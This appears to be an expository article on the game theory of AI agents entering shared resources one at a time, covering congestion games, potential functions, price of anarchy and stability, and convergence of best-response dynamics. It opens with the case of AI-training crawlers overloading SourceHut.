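# Equilibrium dynamics when AI agents are deployed one at a time into shared environments

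## A shared environment as a game that agents join one by one

People usually add AI agents to systems that other agents already use, such as a web server, a road network, a market or an online platform. An agent here is anything that acts for a user or a company without supervision of each step, from a simple download script to an assistant built on a large language model (LLM). Each new agent chooses what serves it best under the conditions it finds. Its arrival changes those conditions for the agents already there, and some of them may change their behaviour too. Models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out whether these changes eventually stop, how well the system performs once they do, and how much the outcome depends on the order in which the agents arrived.

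SourceHut, a small company that hosts software projects and their change histories, has already had trouble of this kind. It spent two weeks of January and February 2025 fending off crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, in this case to feed language models. SourceHut (2025) closed that incident on 6 February, but by 17 March the crawlers were a problem again. SourceHut (2025) logged 168.5 hours of "downtime" for the second incident, but this covers the whole incident, in which the web pages were disrupted and most users could still fetch and upload code. To keep the site up, the company blocked several cloud providers, including Google and Microsoft. It eventually made the browser of every visitor who had not logged in solve a small computing puzzle first.

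SourceHut's founder reported having dozens of brief outages a week and losing 20 to 100% of any given working week to crawlers (DeVault, 2025, *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*). The requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, each making no more than one request in any period SourceHut tried to measure. Ryabitsev-Prime, who runs servers for the Linux kernel project, vouched for the account from experience. In June 2026, SourceHut temporarily switched off many of its web pages after a crawler network got past its defences (SourceHut, 2026). In August, it also complained that projects written largely by AI use an unusually large amount of time on its build servers, which compile and test users' code (SourceHut, 2026).

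SourceHut named no operators, so outsiders don't know how many were behind the crawlers. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, describe the crawlers as competing for the data, which is plausible but goes further than SourceHut's own records. Social-network servers provide a clearer example of individually harmless crawlers adding up to a heavy load. In the forum thread *Are other instance admins running into AI crawlers impacting availability?*, one administrator found a group of AI crawlers generally well behaved, at one request per second or less, but still noticed their combined load.

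*You cannot have our user's data* (DeVault, 2025) drafts a rule requiring crawlers to keep to a rate that does not slow the service for other users. The situation is a game because the harmless rate for one crawler depends on how many others are running, so an operator can't follow the rule by looking only at its own crawler.

### Agents, costs and stable states

Willis and colleagues describe a simpler case. Many assistants, each working for a different user, share an API that can handle only so many requests. Each assistant either sends as many requests as it can or holds back, and if too many don't hold back, everyone waits longer. The assistants don't know one another and have no way to agree on a norm.

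To turn this into a model, number the agents from 1 to $n$. Agent $i$ picks one strategy $s_i$ from those open to it, and the list of everyone's picks, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, is the state of the system. In each state agent $i$ bears a cost $C_i(s)$, which may stand for waiting time, money or failed requests. Its best response is the strategy that costs it least given what all the others are doing now. A state is stable when every agent is already playing a best response, that is, when

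$$C_i(s) \le C_i(s_i', s_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative strategy $s_i'$, where $s_{-i}$ stands for the picks of all the others. Game theorists call this a pure Nash equilibrium; "pure" means that nobody randomises.

Stability in this sense concerns only single agents, and a stable state may be bad for all of them. A social cost, usually the sum of all the agents' costs, measures how bad the state is. Other social costs, such as the load on the busiest resource, can lead to a different judgment of the same state.

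In most of the environments at issue here, agents choose among resources (servers, roads, suppliers), and what matters to each is how many others chose the same ones. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, described the games that now go by the name of congestion games. Each resource $e$ has a cost per user, $f_e(x_e)$, which depends only on the number $x_e$ of agents using it, and an agent's cost is the sum over the resources it uses:

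$$C_i(s) = \sum_{e \in s_i} f_e(x_e).$$

Rosenthal proved that every such game has at least one stable state. His proof uses a potential function, a single number that falls whenever one agent changes its choice to benefit itself.

### Crowding and cost sharing

The function $f_e$ can rise or fall with the number of users, and much of what follows turns on which it does.

Some resources get worse as more agents use them. Suppose two assistants arrive one after the other and each picks one of two servers. Server A always answers in 2 seconds. Server B answers in 1 second with one user and in 2 seconds with two. The first assistant picks B and waits 1 second. The second would wait 2 seconds on either server, so either choice is a best response. The two waits add up to 3 seconds if it picks A and 4 if it picks B, because the first assistant then waits 2 seconds as well. Both states are stable,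 and the second assistant has no reason to prefer the one with the lower total, since its own wait is the same in both.

The crawlers are also an example of crowding, though a congestion game describes them only loosely. In a congestion game, crowding harms everyone who uses a resource equally. A crawler probably loses little when a page is slow, while the site's staff and human visitors lose a good deal. The model therefore likely overstates how much reason the crawlers have to hold back.

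When $f_e$ decreases with the number of users, each additional user makes the resource cheaper for the others. The standard example is a fixed cost that users split. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, studies agents that each need a connection through a network, where every link $e$ has a fixed cost $c_e$ that its users divide equally. The cost per user is then $f_e(x) = c_e/x$, which depends only on the number of users, so a cost-sharing game is also a congestion game and Rosenthal's theorem applies. Agents whose owners jointly rent a server or pay for a data feed play this kind of game. A newcomer lowers the other users' costs, but its own cost does not reflect that benefit, just as it did not reflect the harm to others in the two-server example.

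Many real resources, such as a rented server, get cheaper per user but slower as more users join. Anshelevich and colleagues also analyze links of this kind, where an agent's cost is a delay plus a share of the price.

### Arrival, adjustment and departure

The model so far is static. In *Timing Matters*, Chawla, Naor and colleagues (2016) study a cost-sharing game whose state changes when an agent arrives and chooses a best response to the state it finds, when an incumbent changes its strategy to lower its own cost, or when an agent leaves. The same three events can also be used to model crowding.

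In deployment, arrival is the launch of a new agent. Adjustment occurs when an operator re-prompts or retrains an existing agent to better achieve its current goal, or when the agent itself switches to another server, route or supplier. Departure is a shutdown or a cancelled subscription. Re-prompting an agent with a different goal changes the costs and therefore the game, so it does not count as an arrival, adjustment or departure.

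Like programs, people adjust their behavior. In *Thank you, AI* (2026), a developer describes redirecting links from a self-hosted code server to the large hosting companies, which is a change of resource. Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, expects crawler operators to add a solver for the browser puzzles once enough sites use them. One party's best response thus depends on how many others have already adjusted.

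Any of these events can upset a state that was stable before. Suppose two agents split a server that costs 1.10, so each pays 0.55, and either could have a private one for 0.80. Neither gains by moving. If one departs, the other's cost doubles to 1.10, and its best response is to switch to a private server. When crowding makes a resource worse, a departure instead makes it more attractive, and agents elsewhere may move in. The model must also specify whether incumbents have time to adjust before the next newcomer arrives, which matters a great deal when agents share costs.

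### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

A game may have several stable states of very different quality, so measuring the harm from selfish choice with a single figure requires choosing which state to use. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version of a 1999 conference paper, divide the social cost of the worst stable state by the lowest possible social cost. They first called this the coordination ratio, but it is now known as the price of anarchy. Anshelevich and colleagues use the best stable state instead and call the result the price of stability. They do so because, when a protocol or designer can propose a state to everybody, the natural target is the best one that no agent will leave. The worst stable state matters when nobody proposes one.

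In the two-server example, the lowest possible total is 3 seconds and the stable states have totals of 3 and 4 seconds, so the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 4/3. The gap between the two can be much larger when agents share costs. Suppose $n$ agents each need one of two links. The expensive link costs $n$ and the cheap one costs $1+\varepsilon$, slightly more than 1, and the agents using a link split its cost equally.

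If all $n$ agents are on the expensive link, each pays $n/n = 1$. An agent that moved to the cheap link would be alone there and pay $1+\varepsilon$, so this state is stable, with a social cost of $n$. If all are on the cheap link, each pays $(1+\varepsilon)/n$, and an agent that moved to the expensive link would pay $n$. This state is also stable, and its social cost of $1+\varepsilon$ is the lowest possible. The price of stability is therefore 1, and the price of anarchy is $n/(1+\varepsilon)$, or nearly $n$. With a thousand agents, selfish behaviour on the same two links can lead to either the best outcome or one that costs almost a thousand times as much.

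No other state is stable. Suppose the cheap link costs 1.10 and nine of ten agents are on the expensive link, one move away from the bad state. The lone agent on the cheap link pays 1.10 and would pay 1.00 if it went back. Each of the nine pays 1.11 and would pay only 0.55 if it joined the lone agent. Every agent therefore gains by moving, and the outcome depends on which one moves first. If the lone agent does, all ten end up on the expensive link for a total of 10. If one of the nine does, the rest soon gain by following, and the total drops to 1.10.

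Chawla and colleagues object that both ratios only show that certain states exist, not which of them agents would reach. In the example, if agents arrive one at a time and both links are open from the start, the first would pay 1.10 on the cheap link or 10 on the expensive one. Every later agent has even more reason to take the cheap link, so the bad state never arises. But if the cheap link opens only after ten agents have settled on the expensive one, none of them moves. An eleventh agent joins them, since it would pay 10/11, about 0.91, with them and 1.10 alone on the cheap link. The price of anarchy is the same in both cases, even though the agents end up in different states.

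The price of stability can also be greater than 1, as an example from Anshelevich and colleagues shows. In the three-agent version, the agents can share a link that costs slightly more than 1, or each can use a private link, at costs of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Sharing is cheapest overall, but each agent's share is slightly above 1/3, so the agent with the cheapest private link leaves. The remaining two then pay slightly more than 1/2 each, so the one with the 1/2 link leaves, and then the last agent does too. The only stable state costs 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, about 1.83. For $n$ agents the total is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$, which grows roughly like the logarithm of $n$. They prove that with equal sharing the price of stability is never higher than this sum.

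Both ratios depend on the definitions behind them. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou define social cost as the load on the busiest link and let agents randomise. Suppose two agents each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. Each choosing a link by a fair coin toss is an equilibrium. They choose the same link half the time, so the expected load on the busier link is 1.5, compared with an optimum of 1. If agents cannot randomise, they settle on different links and the ratio is 1.

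### What the basic model assumes about a newcomer

Defining arrival as a best response to the present state requires several assumptions, some of which already look doubtful for the crawlers.

- The newcomer sees the current state. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou assume outright that each agent knows the situation facing all the others. In *Thank you, AI*, by contrast, crawlers went on asking for a code server that no longer existed, through what were apparently millions of "not found" replies, until the log of their requests filled the disk.
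- It optimises exactly, and finds the cheapest strategy however many there are. SourceHut had to ask the administrators of automated tools to fetch updates instead of downloading a whole repository afresh on every run, a habit that presumably wastes resources at both ends.
- It is myopic: it looks at its cost now and ignores what later newcomers and incumbents will do about its choice. A crawler operator with more foresight might have slowed down before SourceHut blocked entire cloud providers.
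- Its objective is fixed. Nobody retrains it to want something else, and experience does not change what it is after.
- It moves alone. In the ten-agent example, two agents that left the dear link together would pay 0.55 each instead of 1, so the bad state lasts only as long as nobody moves in company. Copies of one model, which may well react to the same news in the same way, put this assumption under particular strain.

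The theorems in the next sections hold under these assumptions, and the later sections relax them in turn.

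## When adjustment one agent at a time reaches a stable state

In a congestion game, agents that adjust one at a time eventually stop moving. This is not obvious, because when one agent changes server, it leaves one server less busy and makes another busier. Other agents may move in response, and their moves may give the first agent a reason to go back. These moves can continue forever if the agents adjust at the same time or if the game is not a congestion game.

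### Rosenthal's potential function

Rosenthal's proof attaches a number to every state. For each resource, take its cost with one user, add its cost with two users, and continue up to the present number of users. Then add up the results for all the resources:

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_e \sum_{j=1}^{x_e} f_e(j).$$

We can picture the users of a resource in a queue, where the first is assigned $f_e(1)$, the second $f_e(2)$, and the last $f_e(x_e)$. Only the last user's value matches the actual game, in which every user is assigned $f_e(x_e)$. The order of the queue doesn't change the sum, so any agent can count as the last.

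Suppose agent $i$ leaves resource $e$ for resource $e'$. The sum for $e$ loses its last term, $f_e(x_e)$, which is what the agent was paying. The sum for $e'$ gains a new last term, $f_{e'}(x_{e'}+1)$, which is what the agent pays now. All other sums stay the same, so

$$\Phi(\text{after}) - \Phi(\text{before}) = f_{e'}(x_{e'}+1) - f_e(x_e) = C_i(\text{after}) - C_i(\text{before}).$$

If an agent uses several resources at once, such as the links of a route, the same calculation applies to each resource it drops or takes up. An adjustment by definition lowers the cost of the agent that makes it, so it lowers the potential by the same amount. Because the potential keeps falling, no state can recur, and there are only finitely many states. The adjustments therefore stop, and they can stop only in a stable state.

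The proof does not show how good the final state is. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar remark in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (2004) that the potential has no intuitive meaning as a measure of welfare. In the earlier example of two assistants and two servers, the state with a total wait of 3 seconds and the state with a total wait of 4 seconds both have a potential of 3.

The example of ten agents on two links shows how a bad state can persist. With all ten on the expensive link, the potential is 29.29. If one agent switched to the other link, the potential would rise to 29.39, then fall to 3.22 as the others followed. Agents switch only when doing so lowers the potential, so the initial rise of 0.10 is enough to keep all ten in a state that costs about nine times the optimum.

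### Three agents and two servers

Take three agents that each need one of two servers. On server A everyone waits as many seconds as there are users, and on server B everyone waits twice as many. There are four ways to divide the agents:

| Agents on A | Agents on B | Wait on A | Wait on B | Total wait | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | – | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
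| 0 | 3 | – | 6 | 18 | 12 |

Suppose all three agents start on A, where each waits 3 seconds. One moves to B and waits 2 seconds, which saves it one second and lowers the potential from 6 to 5. No agent can now shorten its wait by moving. An agent going from A to B would wait 4 seconds instead of 2, and the agent on B would wait 3 seconds on A instead of 2. If all three start on B, one agent moves to A and saves 5 seconds, then another moves and saves 2. The potential falls from 12 to 7 to 5, and the agents again end up with two on A and one on B.

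Now suppose all three agents respond at once. Each agent on A expects to wait 2 seconds on B, so they all move there and wait 6. Each then expects to wait 1 second on the empty server A, so they all move back and wait 3. They keep switching between the two servers forever, and the potential alternates between 6 and 12. The proof fails here because each agent calculates its gain assuming the others stay where they are.

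Even-Dar, Kesselman and Mansour also warn, in *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibrium in Load Balancing*, that jobs moving at the same time can all migrate to the less loaded of two machines. Their model has a central controller that lets only one job move at a time. Servers on the open internet have no such controller, so agents that read the same load figures at the same moment could well all move to the same server.

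Random choice can replace the controller. Suppose each agent that would gain by moving tosses a coin and moves only on heads. With all three on A, the probability that exactly one moves is 3/8, and the system is then stable. If none, two or three of them move, they toss again in the next round, and they eventually reach the stable state. Peyton Young proved a general version of this in 2004, and *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) uses it for its own results. Young's result holds in every game where some sequence of single best responses leads from each state to a stable one, and all congestion games have this property.

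### What a newcomer sets off

An arrival raises the potential by the newcomer's own cost, because it adds one last term to the sum for each resource the newcomer uses. Any adjustments that follow lower the potential.

Sometimes no incumbent moves after a newcomer arrives. Suppose that every agent can use any server but uses only one, and that adding users never shortens a server's wait. The newcomer picks the server where it would wait least after joining. Incumbents on that server now have the same wait and the same alternatives as the newcomer, so they stay too.

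Chains appear when some agents can use only some of the servers, perhaps because of permissions or location. Let servers A and C make everyone wait 3 seconds per user, and server B 2 seconds per user. Incumbent P can use A or B, and waits 3 seconds on A. Incumbent Q can use B or C, and waits 2 seconds on B. Neither gains by moving. Then a newcomer arrives that can use only A:

1. The newcomer joins A, where it and P now wait 6 seconds each. The potential rises from 5 to 11.
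2. P moves to B, where it waits 4 seconds. The potential falls to 9.
3. Q, whose wait on B has doubled to 4 seconds, moves to C and waits 3. The potential falls to 8.

P is now alone on B and waits 2 seconds, less than before the newcomer came. Q, which shares no server with the newcomer, waits a second longer.

Even-Dar and colleagues call such a chain a push-out path, following earlier work by Igal Milchtaich. When all agents count equally and each uses one server, the chain never visits the same server twice, so it has fewer moves than there are servers. At any time only one server has more users than before the arrival, and each mover leaves that server for one where it will wait less. The wait on whichever server has the extra user therefore drops with every move, here from 6 seconds to 4 to 3. A departure can start a similar chain in the other direction, as one agent moves into the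 gap and another takes the place the first one left.

Rosenthal's theorem guarantees that the adjustments end once newcomers stop coming. If newcomers come faster than incumbents adjust, the system may never be stable. Even-Dar and colleagues similarly point out that users join and leave even a system that starts out stable, so how quickly it settles again matters.

### How long adjustment takes

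When all costs are whole numbers, each adjustment lowers the potential by at least 1, so the number of adjustments can't exceed the starting potential. This bound is weak if the costs are in the billions.

Fabrikant and colleagues show that some congestion games have states from which reaching any stable state takes exponentially many adjustments, whatever order the agents move in. Their basic construction uses pairs of resources, each pair shared by three agents. Every agent chooses between two bundles. One bundle contains one resource from each of the agent's pairs, and the other contains the remaining resource from each. A resource carries no penalty with one or two users, but a fixed penalty if all three choose it. Finding a stable state then amounts to solving a logic puzzle whose solution is any set of choices where no single switch reduces the total penalty.

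They also prove that finding a stable state in a general congestion game is PLS-complete. Roughly, this means it is as hard as finding any other object whose existence follows from a potential function, so a central planner who knew every cost could also struggle to find one. Finding a stable state that the agents can reach from a given starting point is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists generally believe is harder. An operator who knows a system's full rules may therefore be unable to work out in practice which stable state it will reach.

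Simpler games settle faster. *The Efficiency of Best-Response Dynamics* (Feldman, Snappir and Tamir, 2020), in a survey of earlier results, reports that $n$ agents sharing $m$ resources make at most $mn^2$ adjustments when each agent needs only one resource. For a hundred agents and five servers, the limit is 50,000 adjustments. This bound doesn't cover an assistant that needs both a search tool and a database. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) lists as an open question the worst-case time for agents that each combine a small number of resources.

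The rule for who moves next can make a large difference. Even-Dar and colleagues study jobs of different sizes on identical machines, where each job moves only to reduce the load it experiences, meaning the total size of the jobs on its machine. Since this load depends on which jobs share the machine as well as how many, this is not a congestion game in Rosenthal's sense, but it still has a looser kind of potential, which is the list of machine loads sorted from largest to smallest. A job moves only if its new machine's load, including the job, will be lower than its old machine's load was. Both machines therefore end up below the old machine's former load, and the list moves down in dictionary order. Since there are finitely many possible lists and none can recur, the jobs must eventually stop moving.

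If the controller always picks the largest job that would gain by moving, and that job goes to its best machine, the system settles in at most $n$ moves. A job that has moved to its best machine will gain by leaving only if a larger job joins it there. Under this rule, only jobs of the same size or smaller move later, so each of the $n$ jobs moves at most once.

If the controller picks the smallest job instead, there are starting states from which the number of moves is at least

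$$\frac{(n/K)^K}{2\,K!}, \qquad K = m-1,$$

where $m$ is the number of machines. With 1,000 jobs on 11 machines, this comes to about 14 trillion moves, compared with at most 1,000 when the largest job goes first.

The order in which jobs move can change how many moves it takes to reach a stable state. Suppose jobs of sizes 3, 3, 1 and 1 all start on one machine, and a second machine is empty. If the largest goes first, a 3 moves and then a 1, and both machines carry 4. If the smallest goes first, both 1s move and then a 3. The first machine now carries 3 and the second carries 5, so one of the 1s moves back. That takes four moves instead of two, and with more jobs and machines the small ones go back and forth many more times.

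Agents without a controller have no reason to let the largest go first. For two jobs on the same machine, the smaller one gains more from a given move because it adds less to the load at its destination. If the agents with the most to gain react fastest, smaller jobs may therefore tend to move first, as under the slow rule. A controller can avoid the worst case by picking at random among the jobs that would gain from moving, which limits the expected number of moves to at most $n(n+1)/2$, or 500,500 for 1,000 jobs. The same limit holds if it moves jobs in the order in which they first stood to gain.

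Feldman and colleagues show that the order in which agents adjust can determine which stable state they reach and how good it is. In a potential game, though, they reach one whatever the order.

### Games without a potential function

Some games have no stable state. Suppose a crawler can use either of two entrances to a site, and the site can filter only one at a time. The crawler does better using the unfiltered entrance, and the site does better filtering the entrance the crawler is using. In every state, one of them gains by switching, and four switches bring them back to where they started. This game can't have a potential function, because the function would have to fall at every switch and still return to its starting value.

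Milder changes to the model can have the same effect. According to Even-Dar and colleagues, Milchtaich found in 1996 that when each agent has its own cost function for each machine, a stable state still exists and a suitable sequence of best responses reaches it quickly. He also found that if the agents differ in size as well, there may be no stable state.

A game can also reach a stable state without an obvious potential function. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (Lee, Livanos and colleagues, 2018) models people who divide a limited amount of time among their contacts. Both people in a pair propose an amount of time to spend together, and they spend the smaller of the two. The game appears not to be a potential game, yet best responses made one at a time always converge. When everyone responds at once, the proposals can cycle.

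*Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) studies games without any helpful structure by drawing every payoff independently at random. In large games of this kind, the chance that at least one stable state exists is about 63% ($1 - 1/e$). The paper compares agents that take turns in a fixed cyclic order with agents that move one at a time in random order.

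When agents adjust in a fixed order, the chance of reaching a stable state goes to zero as the number of agents grows, or as at least two agents get more and more options. For forty agents with two options each, the upper bound on this chance is about 0.2%. The reasoning resembles that of the birthday problem. Let $q$ be the smallest number of combinations of the others' choices that any agent can face. When an agent meets a combination it has met before, it responds as it did then, and because the order is fixed, everything after that repeats too. Such a repeat is likely after roughly $\sqrt{q}$ rounds. The chance of hitting a stable state at any one step is about $1/q$, so the chance of hitting one before the repetition begins is around $1/\sqrt{q}$.

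A random order can get agents out of a loop that a fixed order keeps them in. In a three-agent example from Heinrich and colleagues, the fixed order 1, 2, 3 takes the agents through the same four states forever. Under a random order, the turn eventually falls to an agent whose best response leads out of the loop, and the agents end up in the game's only stable state. Random order reaches a stable state in almost all large games that have one. When Heinrich and colleagues wrote, other researchers had proved this only for games with two options per agent, so they relied on simulations for games with more.

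Later proofs fill most of that gap. Johnston and colleagues call a game connected if best responses, made by one agent at a time, can lead from every state that is not stable to every stable state. In a connected game, agents adjusting in random order reach a stable state with probability 1. They prove that, among games with a stable state and no ties, the share that are not connected shrinks exponentially with the number of agents, provided that each agent has few options relative to that number. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) covers games with many options per agent. As the number of options grows, the share of games with a stable state that are not connected approaches 1.3% for three agents and 0.002% for four.

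Two agents are an exception because an agent that gets two turns in a row does nothing on the second, so random order visits the same states as strict alternation, only more slowly. Heinrich and colleagues find that the chance of reaching a stable state is about $\sqrt{\pi/m}$ when each agent has $m$ options, which is 18% for a hundred options. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) recounts that agents that take any improvement, rather than only the best one, reach a stable state with high probability if the game has one.

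Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that when each agent knows only its own preferences and the last state, no rule reaches a stable state in every game that has one. Johnston and colleagues explain why. An agent that is already playing a best response has to stay put because, as far as it knows, the others are content too and the state is stable. Some games in which each agent has two options contain a loop of states, in each of which exactly one agent wants to move. All the others stay put, so agents in the loop go round it forever, even if there is a stable state elsewhere.

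Random games are also a poor sample of the environments AI agents enter. One more user on a real server usually changes the wait only a little, whereas the payoffs in neighbouring states of a random game are unrelated. Potential games are vanishingly rare among random games, but environments that resemble agents crowding onto shared resources are likely to be close to potential games. The results on connected games also don't limit how long agents take to reach a stable state.

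The random-game results are more useful as a warning about having agents update in a fixed order, such as re-optimising every night in the same sequence. In potential games a fixed order is harmless, and Heinrich and colleagues cite a result that it reaches a stable state faster on average than any other order. Where nobody knows whether the environment has a potential, some randomness in the order is probably worth the delay. Their simulations of three-agent games support this. When a larger part of the repeating order was random, the agents reached a stable state more often, but took longer when they did.

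### Measuring play that never settles

The price of anarchy compares the worst stable state with the optimum, so it is of no use for a system that never reaches a stable state. Berger, Feldman and colleagues, in *Dynamic Inefficiency*, replace the stable state with a long-run average. Fix a rule $D$ for who moves next and a starting state $u$, let the agents best respond one at a time, and average the social cost over time:

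$$S(u,D) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} SC(u_t)\right].$$

Here $SC(u_t)$ is the social cost of the state at step $t$. The dynamic inefficiency of the rule is this average for the worst starting state, divided by the lowest possible social cost. If the agents always settle, the average depends only on their final state, and the dynamic inefficiency equals the price of anarchy.

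Berger and colleagues consider only single moves, but the same average can be applied to the three agents that respond all at once. Their total wait alternates between 9 and 18 seconds, which averages 13.5, or 2.25 times the optimum of 6. The game's price of anarchy is 1 because all its stable states are optimal.

Berger and colleagues compare three rules for which agent moves next: a random agent, each agent in a fixed order, or the agent that can improve its position by the largest factor. They test these rules on, among other cases, a scheduling method in which each machine first runs the jobs to which it is relatively well suited. When a stable state exists, the last job finishes in at most on the order of $\log m$ times the optimal time, where $m$ is the number of machines. They also build an example with five machines and no stable state, in which a few jobs keep moving in response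 to one another and disturb $n$ others. With random moves, the dynamic inefficiency in this example grows at least like $\log\log n$, so no bound that depends only on the number of machines can hold. That growth is too slow to matter much in practice, but for fixed turns they report a lower bound that grows in proportion to $n$.

None of the three rules is best in every setting. Suppose a planner places a facility on a line at the average of the agents' reported locations, and each agent tries to minimize its squared distance from the facility. On its turn, an agent can misreport its location to move the facility to its true location, so no state is stable unless all the agents want the facility in the same place.

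Suppose nine agents want the facility at 0 and one wants it at 1. The best location is 0.1, with an average cost of 0.09. If the agents take turns, the facility spends nine turns out of ten at 0, where the average cost is 0.1, and one at 1, where it is 0.9. The long-run average is 0.18, twice the optimum. Berger and colleagues find the same factor of 2 when the order is random. If the agent with the largest improvement always moves, the facility alternates between 0 and 1, because agents that are already satisfied never get a turn. The average cost is then 0.5, or 5.6 times the optimum, and this ratio grows in proportion to the number of agents.

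The ranking is reversed in another of their games. Three sellers choose places along a street, each trying to be closest to as many customers as possible, and the social goal is to maximize the number of customers who go to the seller with the fewest. If the next to move is always the seller who would gain most by moving, the outcome stays within a constant factor of the best possible. With random or fixed turns, the ratio between the best outcome and the one reached grows at least in proportion to the number of available places.

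## Newcomers that choose once: the cost of the worst arrival order

Incumbents do not always adjust. An operator may write one supplier's address into an agent's code, or sign a one-year contract, and then leave the agent's first choice in place. The extreme case is a one-round walk, in which agents enter an empty system in some order, and each plays a best response on arrival and never moves again. An early agent may then occupy a resource that a later agent needs more. The results below apply to resources that get worse with use. The next section covers cost sharing, where arrivals follow different rules.

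### Two agents, two orders

Suppose each user of server A waits one second for every user on it, and each user of server B waits 1.5 seconds for every user on it. Agent 1 can use either server, but agent 2 can use only A.

If agent 1 arrives first, it picks A, where it waits 1 second instead of 1.5 on B. Agent 2 then has to join it on A, so both wait 2 seconds, for a total of 4. If agent 2 arrives first, it takes A. Agent 1 would then wait 2 seconds on A but 1.5 on B, so it picks B, and the total is 2.5 seconds, the lowest possible. The total wait is therefore 1.6 times as long when agent 1 arrives first.

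One later move can undo the loss caused by the bad arrival order. Agent 1 can cut its wait from 2 seconds to 1.5 by moving to B, which also reduces agent 2's wait to 1 second. The loss is permanent only if agent 1 can't or won't move.

Bilò (2011), in *A Unifying Tool for Bounding the Quality of Non-Cooperative Solutions*, measures the loss in a given game by

$$\max_W \frac{SC(s_W)}{\min_s SC(s)},$$

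where $W$ runs over every arrival order and every way of breaking ties, $s_W$ is the state in which the walk ends, and $SC$ is the social cost. The highest value over all games of a certain kind is the competitive ratio for that kind of game. The term comes from the study of online algorithms, which must deal with each request before seeing the next. The comparison is a demanding one, because the optimum is what a planner could achieve by placing all the agents at once, with full knowledge of who was coming.

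### Why early commitment costs more than a bad stable state

When the cost of every resource rises linearly with its number of users, the price of anarchy is exactly 5/2. For one-round walks, Christodoulou, Mirrokni and Sidiropoulos proved in 2006 that the ratio is at most $2+\sqrt5$, or about 4.24. *Performance of One-Round Walks in Linear Congestion Games* (Flammini, 2011) gives games whose ratios come arbitrarily close to this bound, so it cannot be lowered.

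Bilò gives a short proof of the upper bound. When resource $e$ has $x$ users, it costs each of them $a_e x$. Let $k_e$ be the number of users of $e$ at the end of the walk and $o_e$ the number in the optimum. The social cost is $\sum_e a_e k_e^2$ at the end of the walk and $\sum_e a_e o_e^2$ in the optimum.

Consider one agent at the moment it arrives. It pays no more than it would have paid for the resources it uses in the optimum. Each of those has at most $k_e$ users at that moment, so the agent would have paid at most $a_e(k_e+1)$ for it. Now add up these comparisons for all the agents. The first user of a resource paid $a_e$ on arrival, the second $2a_e$, and so on, which gives

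$$\sum_e a_e\,\frac{k_e(k_e+1)}{2} \;\le\; \sum_e a_e\,o_e(k_e+1).$$

The left side is Rosenthal's potential for the final state. The rest is arithmetic. For all whole numbers $k$ and $o$ from zero up,

$$k^2 \;\le\; (2+\sqrt5)\,o^2 + (1+\sqrt5)\left[\frac{k(k+1)}{2} - o(k+1)\right].$$

We multiply this by $a_e$ and sum over the resources. The bracketed terms sum to at most zero by the first inequality, so the social cost is at most $2+\sqrt5$ times the optimum.

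The proof for stable states differs in the left side of the first inequality. In a stable state, each agent prefers its strategy at its current cost, so the left side is the social cost itself, $\sum_e a_e k_e^2$. Since $o(k+1)$ is at most $k^2/3 + 5o^2/3$, the ratio is at most 5/2. In a one-round walk, each agent preferred its strategy only at its cost on arrival. On a crowded resource, that cost was on average about half of each user's final cost.

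Having a large population of small agents does not help much. Vinci (2016), in *Non-Atomic One-Round Walks in Polynomial Congestion Games*, treats the agents as a continuous flow and finds a ratio of exactly 4 for linear costs. When costs are proportional to load, the 4 can be derived by dropping the $+1$ terms above. Half the social cost is then at most $\sum_e a_e o_e k_e$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the square root of the product of the social cost and the optimum, so the social cost is at most four times the optimum. For a stable state, the same argument applies without the factor of one half, and the ratio is 1. Stable states can be worse than optimal only if some resources also have a fixed delay, and even then the price of anarchy is just 4/3.

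The higher bound for one-round walks doesn't mean that arrivals do worse than the worst stable state in every game. Bilò gives a game with three agents and three resources that reaches the price of anarchy of 5/2. Each user's cost is 5 times the number of users on the first resource, 2 times on the second and 3 times on the third. Agent 1 needs either the first two resources or the third. Agent 2 needs either the first or the other two, and agent 3 needs either the second or the third.

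The optimum gives each agent its own resource, for a total of 10. There is also a stable state with a total of 25, in which agents 1 and 2 both use their pairs and agent 3 uses the third resource. Agents that arrive one at a time never reach that state. They reach the optimum unless agent 2 arrives first and breaks a tie the wrong way, which gives a total of 20.

### What a bad order looks like

In the two-server example, the bad order puts the more flexible agent first. *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing* (Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues, 2010) gives a larger example with the same pattern. It has identical servers numbered 1 to 36, and each agent's wait equals the number of agents on its server. An agent with label $i$ can use servers 1 to $i$. Each label from 1 to 36 has one agent, labels 1 to 9 have a second, and labels 1 to 4 have a third. If every agent uses the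 server that matches its label, the total wait is 83.

Suppose instead that the agents with the highest labels arrive first, and each picks the least busy server it can use, choosing the lowest-numbered one in a tie. Agent 36 takes server 1, agent 35 takes server 2, and so on, down to agent 19 on server 18. Servers 19 to 36 then stay empty for good, because every agent that could have used them has already settled elsewhere. The remaining agents pile up on the low-numbered servers, and the total wait is about three times as high as it could have been. With more servers and more groups of agents, the ratio approaches 4. Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that it can't exceed 4.06 for equal agents on identical servers.

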